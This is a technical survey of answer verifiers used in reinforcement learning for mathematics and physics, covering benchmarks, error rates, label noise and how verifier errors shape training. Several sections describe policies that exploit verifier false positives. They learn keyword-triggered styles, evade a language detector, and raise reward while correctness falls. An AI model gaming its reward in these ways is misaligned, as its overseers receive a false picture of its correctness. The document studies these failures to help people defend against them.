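Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built VerifierBench from more than 1.3 million responses. They discarded those on which three small Qwen2.5 models agreed, then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest with several prompts. They moved responses on which its verdicts agreed to a pool of training data, and people labelled those still in dispute. This concentrates difficult cases but also removes any answer that the three related models misjudged in the same way.

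Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, did not select for disagreement. They collected university-level and competition questions in four sciences and had one model, QwQ-32B, answer each of them. (Another benchmark, by Yan and colleagues, has the same name.)

Principia VerifyBench, which Meta researchers and university colleagues describe in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, is the smallest. It contains answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. The researchers sampled 100 answers that Math-Verify accepted and OpenAI's o3 rejected, and 100 that Math-Verify rejected and o3 accepted. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both judges agreed.

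| | VerifierBench | VerifyBench | Principia VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Over 50 models, 15 datasets | QwQ-32B, 3,989 questions | GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B |
| Selection | Disputed verdicts | None by verdict | Math-Verify and o3 disagree |
| Human labels | Correct, incorrect or invalid | Correct or incorrect; agreement 0.88 to 0.92 | 75 equivalent, 93 not equivalent |
| Published measures | Accuracy, F1 | Accuracy, recall | Agreement, precision, recall |
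| Leading verifier | CompassVerifier-32B, 90.8% | Qwen3-14B, 91.1% with full responses and room to reason | GPT-OSS-120B, 95.2% |

None of these percentages estimates accuracy in training. Math-Verify agreed with the human labels on only 5.95% of Principia VerifyBench, but this follows from selecting items on which exactly one of Math-Verify and o3 is right, so that their scores must add up to 100%. The set shows that Math-Verify can accept wrong answers when the answers are complex, since it accepted 88 of the 93 that people judged not equivalent. Nobody can turn this into a false-positive rate without knowing how many answers the researchers searched to find them.

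Benchmarks also use different rules to label answers. In VerifyBench, annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the correct result but stated a different final answer. VerifierBench treats an unsimplified expression as wrong when the question asks for simplification, and excludes numerical answers whose tolerance is unclear. A verifier built to a different specification may score lower on these benchmarks because it follows that specification.

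### Which verifiers make which errors

Verifiers trained for the task outperformed general models on VerifierBench. CompassVerifier-32B scored 84.1% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 63.9% for GPT-4o. It had the advantage of training data from the same collection as the test, although without overlap. It also benefited from the requirement that models give a verdict directly, because general models could not first work through whether two answers were equivalent.

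Liu and colleagues report accuracy *A* and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but not the two error rates. The published numbers still limit what those rates can be. The share of all items that are correct and accepted is

$$\frac{F_1(1-A)}{2(1-F_1)}$$

On mathematics, the correct answers that CompassVerifier-32B accepted make up 33.5% of all items, so at least that share of the items must be correct. The figure for GPT-4o is 9.7%, so it accepted at most 29% of the correct answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another general model, had similar accuracy to GPT-4o, at 59.7%, but by the same arithmetic it accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

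This complicates Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that model-based verifiers tend to accept answers. Part of their evidence is that most disputed samples in VerifierBench turned out to be incorrect. But on the mathematics items, GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting correct answers.

The usual contrast between strict specialized verifiers and lenient general ones is also poorly supported. Li and colleagues draw it from VerifyBench, and their published percentages are consistent with 362 correct answers out of 999 in mathematics and 876 out of 997 in physics. The false-positive rates below are calculated from those counts, for the setting in which verifiers saw the full response and could write up to 4,000 tokens.

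| Verifier | Mathematics: recall | Mathematics: false-positive rate | Physics: recall | Physics: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C (specialized) | 65% | 7% | 95% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (specialized) | 81% | 27% | 89% | 17% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B (specialized) | 88% | 42% | 98% | about 30% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 80% | 12% | 99% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (general) | 79% | 31% | 99% | 24% |

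xVerify, a discriminative verifier, is the only strict specialist in the table. The general-verifier model is the most lenient of the five despite its specialized training. Qwen3-14B has fairly high recall and a moderate false-positive rate, and its *J* is the highest of the five in both subjects.

The physics results also show why accuracy is a poor summary. Qwen3-14B was 97% accurate but accepted 17 of the 121 wrong answers. Because 88% of the answers were correct, these mistakes barely lowered its accuracy. With so few wrong answers, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 9% to 21%.

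The newest of these comparisons, on Principia VerifyBench, favours recent general models. The published precision and recall give these counts:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 10 | 4 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 15 | 4 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 5 | 14 |

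*Reasoning over mathematical objects* attributes the specialized verifiers' lower scores mainly to low recall. This is true of CompassVerifier, but general-verifier's main error was accepting wrong answers. General-verifier also seems to have given no usable verdict on about ten items. The differences among the top four verifiers are too small to rank them. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 95.2% has an interval of roughly 91% to 98%, and some of the answers it judged were its own.

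Prompts and settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On the hard part of the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, CompassVerifier-32B's accuracy fell from 89.7% with its own prompt to 86.8% with the benchmark's prompt, and xVerify couldn't follow the benchmark's prompt. In VerifyBench, Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's recall on mathematics was 92% with an output limit of eight tokens and 48% with a limit of 4,000, while its accuracy hardly changed. They don't explain the drop, so the published figures may contain an error.

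The results for general-verifier vary even more. When Huang and colleagues tested it on mathematics answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its precision and recall implied a false-positive rate of about 1% to 3%, depending on the dataset. In VerifyBench, where it had to use a prompt written for xVerify, the rate was 42%. A developer can use these test sets to shortlist verifiers, but can only find out which has acceptable error rates by auditing them with the project's own prompt and answers.

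Verifier performance should also be examined separately for each answer type. On VerifierBench, the similarly sized models that Liu and colleagues compared with CompassVerifier-7B all scored below 40% F1 on sequences, where several elements must match in order. Physics problems that ask for several results may pose the same difficulty if the verifier has to judge them all at once.

### Errors in the labels

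Human labels are slow to produce, so many audits rely on a strong model for labels, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The kappa between GPT-4o and their human annotators was 0.93 overall and ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across the five datasets.

Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0.93, together with the F1 of 0.98 that Huang and colleagues report, implies that GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed on roughly 3% of answers, not 7%, because kappa is not percent agreement. That level of agreement is high enough to establish that a rule-based checker misses 14% of correct answers, but not to tell excellent verifiers apart.

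Suppose a verifier agrees with GPT-4o's labels 98% of the time, and 3% of those labels are wrong. The verifier's true error rate could be anywhere from 1%, if it was right in every disagreement, to 5%, if it was wrong in every disagreement and also repeated every labelling error. A perfect verifier would score only 97% against these labels, so it would rank below this one, which repeats some of GPT-4o's mistakes. A verifier trained on GPT-4o's verdicts is especially likely to repeat them.

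Label errors distort estimates most when one kind of answer is rare. In the invented audit, labellers marked 12 of 400 rejected answers on harder problems as correct. If they mistakenly label 2% of wrong answers as correct, about eight of those 12 are labelling errors. Correcting these errors would raise the estimated recall on harder problems from 78% to about 91%.

If the labeller's own error rates are known, the developer can correct for them. Let *q* be the share of a stratum labelled correct, *f* the labeller's false-positive rate and *m* its false-negative rate. The true share of correct answers is then

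$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

The denominator is the labeller's own *J*. When *q* is close to *f*, however, the corrected value is so uncertain that relabelling is better. In the example, a second person could check the 12 answers in a few minutes, and could do the same for the four answers labelled wrong among the 200 accepted on easier problems. To estimate *f* and *m*, the developer can mix in answers already known to be right or wrong, such as rewrites of the reference that are equivalent by construction, although these are usually easier to judge than real rollouts.

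Adding model judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Judges can therefore agree on a wrong label, so people should check some of the unanimous labels as well as the disputed ones.

Human annotators also make mistakes and disagree. Principia VerifyBench excludes 32 of its original 200 answers because the annotators did not give the same definite judgment. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the scores no longer cover ambiguous answers, which a verifier must still accept or reject during reinforcement learning. An audit should count ambiguous answers separately and report the error rates twice, once treating them all as correct and once treating them all as wrong. If 2% of the answers are ambiguous, a claim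 of 98% accuracy depends on how the specification classifies them.

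## How verifier errors change what the policy learns

How much a verifier's errors harm training depends on how often they occur and which answers they affect. If a verifier accepts every correct answer with one probability and every wrong answer with a lower one, its errors weaken the training signal without changing the signal's direction. Errors that favour particular wrong answers can do far more damage at the same error rate.

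### Errors that depend only on correctness

Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As before, *R* is the verifier's recall and *F* its false-positive rate. A correct answer earns an average reward of *R* and a wrong one earns *F*, so

$$E[r \mid c] = F + (R - F)\,c = F + Jc$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this formula. If a share *b* of the policy's answers to a problem is correct, the average reward on that problem is *F* + *Jb*. Subtracting this average gives the expected advantage:

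$$(F + Jc) - (F + Jb) = J(c - b)$$

With an exact check, the advantage would be *c* − *b*. The false-positive rate cancels because it raises every answer's reward and the average reward by the same amount, which leaves *J*(*c* − *b*).

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues measured two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model verifier, discussed earlier, rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table gives the expected advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, for a problem that the policy solves 40% of the time.

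| Verifier | *J* | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 1 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Rules | 0.896 | +0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language model | 0.502 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

On average, even the language model's rewards push the policy towards correct answers and away from wrong ones, but only half as strongly as those from an exact check. A higher learning rate would restore the full strength of the push, but it would also amplify the effect of random variation in the rewards, which has not shrunk because each reward is still 0 or 1.

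The sign of *J* matters more than its size. When *J* is zero, the reward gives the policy no useful signal. When *J* is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of noisy rewards, shows that the policy then learns to favor wrong answers.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is *F* + *Jb*. The standard deviation is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and *Rate or Fate?* derives the gap between the average advantage of correct answers and that of wrong ones:

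$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The table gives this gap for the same two verifiers at three base rates, assuming large groups.

| Base rate | Exact check | Rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 4.33 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

On problems that the policy solves 5% of the time, the language model preserves only 23% of the gap, although its *J* is 0.5. An exact check would accept only 5% of answers, so each acceptance would carry a large advantage. The language model accepts 36% of answers, most of them wrong, so each acceptance carries a much smaller advantage. The rules do worst on easy problems. When the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, an exact check would reject 10% of answers, while the rules reject almost 20%, and half of those rejections are mistakes.

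The gap is also a signal-to-noise ratio, because *J* measures the signal and the standard deviation measures the noise. The number of rollouts needed for an equally reliable update is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap. Training with the language model as verifier would take about four times as many rollouts as training with an exact check at a base rate of 40%, and about 19 times as many at 5%.

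Cai and colleagues point out that scaling or shifting every reward by a constant doesn't change the normalized advantages, so corrections for known error rates have to come after normalization.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The derivation assumes that verifier errors are random. Systematic errors break this assumption because they depend on some other feature of the question or the response. Cai and colleagues show that systematic errors add a second term to the update, which is the covariance, among equally correct answers, between the verdict and the gradient of the response's log-probability. In practice, training then favours any feature of a response that correlates with acceptance.

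Suppose 40% of the policy's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.46. If the errors are random, a wrong answer's expected advantage is −0.36, regardless of its format. If the wrong answers it accepts are instead exactly those in some unusual format, they get an advantage of +0.54, the same as correct answers, and all other wrong answers get −0.46. The average over all wrong answers is still −0.36 and *J* is still 0.9. But the policy has a second way to get a full reward, and writing in the format may be much easier to learn than solving the problem.

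Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Many systematic errors don't meet this condition. In one study they cite, incomplete tests for programming tasks raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.2. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so training was not reinforcing them.

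False negatives can be systematic too. If the verifier rejects one way of writing an answer, the policy can switch to another, but switching doesn't help if the verifier rejects that whole type of answer.

### Experiments with injected errors

Egashira and colleagues compared these kinds of error directly by training two models to add decimals. They set the difficulty so that both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when trained with an exact check. Each model trained for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 questions per step. The table shows the percentage of correct responses on 500 new questions. The keywords are ordinary words that made the verifier accept any response containing them.

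| Errors in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random: accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random: rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
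| Accepts a keyword linked to a harmless habit | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts a keyword linked to a harmful habit | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, even when the verifier misjudged half of one kind of answer. They lowered OLMo's score by up to 13.5 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay, but for a project with a fixed budget, OLMo's result would be a loss.

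Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo learned to write English that the language detector misclassified.

The two keywords show why the outcome is hard to predict from an error rate. Each model learned the style of response in which its rewarded word normally occurs, rather than just inserting the word into its usual solutions. One keyword belonged to a conversational opening, and the model could still calculate correctly after writing it. The other belonged to a style in which the model wrote a computer program and then made up its output, and training on it destroyed the model's ability to do the sums.

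Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call the conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have had under an exact check, so it is positive when those responses are more accurate than average. They then used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Share of responses with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
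|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Training collapsed when a phrase that appeared with wrong answers was common. When such a phrase was rarer, the policy stopped using it before the false reward could reinforce it, and training proceeded almost normally. Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare, and accuracy stopped improving once nearly every response contained them.

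Two further results are evidence against judging a verifier by its initial false-positive rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. This lowered the initial rate, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because the one-sided reward pushed it to guess too high or too low. They also made the harmful keyword work only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was severely delayed but did not fully collapse, and when it worked 50% of the time, the policy stopped exploiting it.

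These results all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers inserted, though the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model and with two other training algorithms. A real verifier will usually have several weaknesses at once, and nobody knows in advance what triggers them.

### How much error training tolerates

Several studies conclude that reinforcement learning still works well with a poor verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. It learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were reversed, which makes *J* zero. These results are close to what the theory predicts, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only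 slower learning.

The choice of model and benchmark may make these results look better than they are. Gupta and Joshi also review work in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, that model could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, which suggests it had seen them before. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Good scores from a Qwen model on an old benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a verifier's errors did no harm.

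The effect of verifier errors also depends on how researchers inject them. In an April 2026 study by Plesner and colleagues, also covered by Gupta and Joshi, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, while reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that many groups contain only wrong answers. Flipping every verdict in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so all the advantages are still zero. But when each verdict has a 10% chance of flipping independently, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one false acceptance. If only one answer is accepted, it gets an advantage of +2.65.

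The same group's later paper, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, uses real model judges instead of injected errors. Its tasks are medical, legal and financial questions graded against criteria, so its results may not carry over to answer verifiers. Inexpensive judges often trained policies about as well as expensive ones. A judge's agreement with stronger judges, measured by F1, only loosely predicted how well the policy trained. On the harder medical questions, two judges had an F1 of about 0.76. One trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to a score close to the best in the study. The other was the untrained policy itself, and training with it left the policy below its starting score. The study does not examine which errors lead to which training outcomes, so it can't explain the difference.

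Other experiments show large losses although *J* stays positive. In one by Cai and colleagues, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format, so *J* was at least 0.35 for every format. Yet the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. Noisy rewards also damaged abilities unrelated to the training problems. A Llama model's score on school science questions dropped from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with noisy rewards, but did not change after training with clean ones.

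Wrong reference answers can do more harm than random flips. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error explains much of the disagreement, and calculating *J* separately for each problem shows how. Suppose the correct answer is 12. If a typo changes the reference to 17,034, the policy will almost never match it, so almost every response gets 0 and the problem effectively drops out of training. If the reference is instead 24, because whoever solved the problem forgot to divide by two, the policy may make the same mistake. Suppose it does so in 30% of its responses and gets 40% right. Recall on this problem is then 0 and the false-positive rate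 is 50%, so *J* is −0.5 and each update reinforces the mistake. A dataset with a few such problems can have a high average *J* and still train the policy to get them wrong.

This reasoning applies when most references are right. When all of them are wrong, random ones are worse because they leave no signal. Egashira and colleagues note that Zhu and Kang's training collapsed with random references, while wrong answers written by a model only reduced the gains. Some of those "wrong" answers were actually right, and Gupta and Joshi put the share at 16.4%.

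Training settings explain some of the remaining differences. The mean-field theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that when *J* is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that this holds only without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With one, the policy settles at a point that depends on *J*, so longer training would not necessarily close the gap.

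### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model what happens when a policy learns to exploit false positives. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. As above, *p* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward. Let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or one minus precision. The share of all answers that are correct is then

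$$p(1-q)$$

Training raises *p*, but nothing in the reward restrains *q*. The table follows an invented run.

| Step | Reward *p* | Wrong share of accepted answers *q* | Correct answers *p*(1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The reward rises steadily by 0.15 every hundred steps. Correctness improves at first and then falls below its starting point.

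Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls whenever *p* times the rate of increase of *q* exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rate of increase of *p*. At step 100 in the example, a small shift among the accepted answers is enough to cancel the benefit of a higher reward. If the reward rises by 0.01, correctness falls when *q* rises by more than about 0.012.

They also derive when *q* grows. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then *q* grows if and only if

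$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative. For given directions it increases with *q*, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so exploitation can reinforce itself. The first term can be positive or negative. It is negative when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour correct answers over accepted errors. If it is negative enough, the accepted errors die out. Learning to solve the problems properly can therefore protect the policy, but is not guaranteed to.

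Reward data cannot distinguish the run in the table from one in which every accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the prompts, responses, verdicts, model parameters and gradients has the same probability distribution in both cases, because the true correctness of an accepted answer never enters the training process. Any alarm that uses only this record will therefore go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

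These results are worst-case because they treat every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong as possible. A mathematician reading the responses could rule out some of these divisions, but the mathematician's labels would be new information, and the proof shows that some such information is necessary.

False negatives also make it harder to tell why reward is rising. If the policy solves half the problems and the verifier's recall is 80%, the average reward from correct answers is 0.40. The policy can raise this to 0.50 by learning to write its answers in forms the verifier recognises, without solving any more problems.

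### When many problems accept the same mistake

In the model by Moya and colleagues, the directions of parameter change determine whether accepted errors spread. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, study how these directions combine across problems and find that accepting one wrong answer on many problems is more dangerous than the same number of acceptances divided among different wrong answers.

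The reason is that all problems train the same parameters. Suppose the policy gives a particular wrong answer equally often on every problem, the verifier accepts it on a share *u* of them, and the average reward is *p* on each. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its advantage before normalization is 1 − *p*. Where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is −*p*. If what the policy learns on one problem carries over fully to the others, the net push is

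$$u(1-p) - (1-u)p = u - p$$

The net push on a mistake is the fraction of problems on which the verifier accepts it, minus the average reward *p*. If *p* is 0.5, a mistake accepted on 10% of problems gets −0.4, so the rejections on other problems suppress it, while a mistake accepted on 90% gets +0.4 and spreads. The formula does not include the verifier's overall false-positive rate. Because *p* rises during training, a mistake can spread early and decline later.

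Li and colleagues tested this on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer on each problem, so its false-positive rate on a fixed set of answers stayed constant as they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted mistake, training reduced this share to 2.5% and the model reached 97% accuracy. When all 64 problems shared one mistake, the share after training averaged 16%, with large differences between runs, and accuracy was 84%. Sharing the mistake made no difference when they trained a separate copy of the model on each problem, which confirms that the effect depends on the problems sharing parameters.

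They also compared two repairs to a verifier. One removed a mistake that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed an equal number of scattered mistakes. The two repairs would look equal in an audit that counted accepted errors. Removing the shared mistake raised accuracy by 8 points more at one learning rate and by 38 points more at a rate three times higher. The average reward stayed above 0.97 in both cases, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

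The model in these experiments has about 100,000 parameters and writes two-digit answers. The researchers put the mistakes into it before reinforcement learning began. Whether a mistake spreads or declines also depends on the learning rate. Li and colleagues offer their result as a hypothesis about language models, where a shared mistake would more often be the same kind of error than the same wrong answer. For example, if a verifier for physics problems ignores a missing minus sign, the policy could drop the sign on any problem. By contrast, a single faulty reference answer affects only one problem. The keyword triggers used by Egashira and colleagues, which worked on every question, also fit the hypothesis.

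### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

Gupta and Joshi state that false positives harm training more than false negatives at equal *J*. Their evidence is the code-generation experiment in *Rate or Fate?*, which used random errors. At *J* = 0.3, a policy trained mostly with false negatives scored 16.0 and one trained mostly with false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards. The loss with mostly false positives was therefore 6.2 points, about 30% more than the 4.8 points lost with mostly false negatives.

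The signal-to-noise calculation predicts such a difference when correct answers are scarce. When error rates are low, a false-positive rate *F* reduces the effective number of rollouts by a fraction of about *F*/*b*, and a false-negative rate *M* reduces it by about *M*/(1 − *b*). At a base rate of 10%, one point of false positives does as much harm as nine points of false negatives. At 50% the two do equal harm, and at 90% one point of false negatives does as much harm as nine points of false positives. Each randomly misjudged rollout does the same harm in either direction, but hard problems produce more wrong answers for the verifier to misjudge, so false positives do more harm there.

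Egashira and colleagues injected noise into the verifier and got mixed results on which type of error does more harm. Accepting half of the wrong answers and rejecting half of the correct ones both give a *J* of 0.5. Qwen's final accuracy was slightly lower with the false positives, at 82.2% compared with 84.1% with the false negatives. OLMo did worse with the false negatives, reaching 80.0% compared with 87.4% with the false positives. OLMo's accuracy passes 90% with a clean verifier, so it should spend more of its training in the range where false negatives do more harm. Qwen's smaller difference is in the opposite direction and may be due to chance.

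Comparisons of real verifiers mostly favour rules, but they don't isolate the type of error. Cai and colleagues trained four policies with rules and with a language-model judge. Averaged across six benchmarks, the policies scored 1.2 to 11.5 points higher when trained with rules. Training with the judge made the Llama policy worse. The judge was apparently given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, so a verifier that compares answers might do better. When they used a small model to recheck a sample of the answers that the rules had rejected, one policy improved by 0.4 points and the other three got worse by 1.5 to 1.8. Xu and colleagues had more success with the same approach. According to Gupta and Joshi, recovering the answers that rules had wrongly rejected raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

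Whether recovering missed answers is worthwhile depends on how many the rules miss and how hard the problems are. The table compares three verifiers with invented error rates, assuming random errors. Each figure is the number of rollouts graded by an exact check that would be as informative as 100 rollouts graded by the verifier.

| Verifier | Base rate 40% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Good rules: 95% recall, no false positives | 92 | 95 |
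| Poor rules: 50% recall, no false positives | 38 | 49 |
| Hybrid: 95% recall, 5% false positives | 80 | 45 |

On mathematics problems where the rules already have 95% recall, a 5% rate of false positives makes the hybrid worse than the rules alone, even if those errors are random. On general science questions, where the rules miss half of the correct answers, the hybrid is about twice as useful as the rules alone for problems of medium difficulty. This advantage disappears once the base rate of correct answers drops to about 6%.

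False negatives can also do more harm than false positives when they are concentrated in one type of answer. If the rules reject every answer of that type, it is reasonable to accept a few wrong ones to get some training signal.

This comparison is a best case for the hybrid because it assumes the 5% false positive rate is fixed. The rate will rise if the policy can learn to trigger the false positives. In the decimal-sum experiments, the worst random errors lowered the score by 13.5 points, while exploitable false positives lowered it by 16 to 92. A developer deciding whether to add a model to the rules therefore needs to know how many false positives the model produces and how easily the policy could reproduce them.

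## Building a dedicated verifier for mathematics and physics answers

When rule-based checks reject too many correct answers, a developer can prompt an existing language model to act as the verifier or train a smaller one. Training takes more work at the start, but a small model returns verdicts faster and can learn the project's definition of a correct answer. In both cases, the developer has to decide what input the model gets, whether it reasons before giving a verdict, how large it is and whether it can run code.

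### What the verifier reads

Every verifier needs the reference and the policy's answer, and for many problems it also needs the question. One item in VerifierBench, the test set that Liu and colleagues built, applies square roots and squares in turn to the number 8. The reference is 2√2 and the response ends in √8, which the annotators marked correct because the question did not require a simplified answer. Under the same labelling rules, √8 would be wrong if the question had required one. A verifier given only the two answers could not get both cases right. The question also shows whether one of several listed values is enough, and which unit a bare number has.

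Some developers leave the question out of the verifier's input and simplify the problems instead. In *UloRL*, a Tencent report on training with very long responses, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a generative verifier that compares only the two answers, such as 1/2 and "one half". To make its task easier, they removed questions with several parts, shortened the reference answers and deleted problems whose reference answers were very long, such as matrices. Rules handle these answers worst, so the policy did not train on the problems for which a model-based verifier would have been most useful.

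A verifier that reads the question may try to solve it and then grade against its own solution instead of the reference answer. Liu and colleagues guard against this in the evaluation prompt for CompassVerifier, their family of trained verifiers, by stating that the reference answer is always correct and the question is valid.

The developer must also choose whether to give the verifier the whole response or only the extracted answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the verifiers in *xVerify* on whole responses. Such a verifier can find an unboxed answer and recognize when a model corrected its first answer. This helps most in benchmark scoring, where responses come from many models in many formats. It helps less in reinforcement learning, because the developer writes the policy's prompt and can require a boxed answer.

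Extracting the final answer also helps because a full response may be too long for the verifier. Du and colleagues let their policy write up to 128,000 tokens, while Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on sequences of at most 32,768, and the versions of xVerify built on Google's Gemma 2 accept only about 8,000. Passing the verifier the whole response also gives the policy far more text with which to influence the verdict.

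### Reasoning, size and speed

The measured benefit of written reasoning is inconsistent, even though it seems like it should help when two formulas look different. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) compares verifiers on the hard part of VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) and on SCI-Bench, a set of 2,500 scientific answers. The table gives the accuracy of some of these verifiers. The last row is the paper's own verifier, which can run code.

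| Verifier | Output | VerifyBench, hard part | SCI-Bench | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-7B | Verdict only | 85.2% | 85.7% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | Reasoning first | 82.6% | 84.2% | 235 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Verdict only | 88.9% | 85.3% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Reasoning first | 86.5% | 85.5% | 213 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning first | 87.7% | 82.6% | 1,885 |
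| OpenAI o3 | Reasoning first | 88.7% | 87.5% | 207 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | Reasoning and code | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |

Reasoning lowered CompassVerifier's accuracy in three of the four comparisons, though the hard part of VerifyBench has only 1,000 answers, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to reason also had mixed effects, raising its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on their main test set but lowering it from 96.2% to 95.9% on unfamiliar datasets. It also raised the cost of judging the main set from $13.09 to $20.15.

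One plausible explanation is that most comparisons need no calculation. A model deciding whether "option C" matches "C" gains nothing from 200 tokens of reasoning, which may even lead it to the wrong verdict. Reasoning should help more with expressions that require algebra, so a developer should compare the verifier with and without reasoning for each type of answer.

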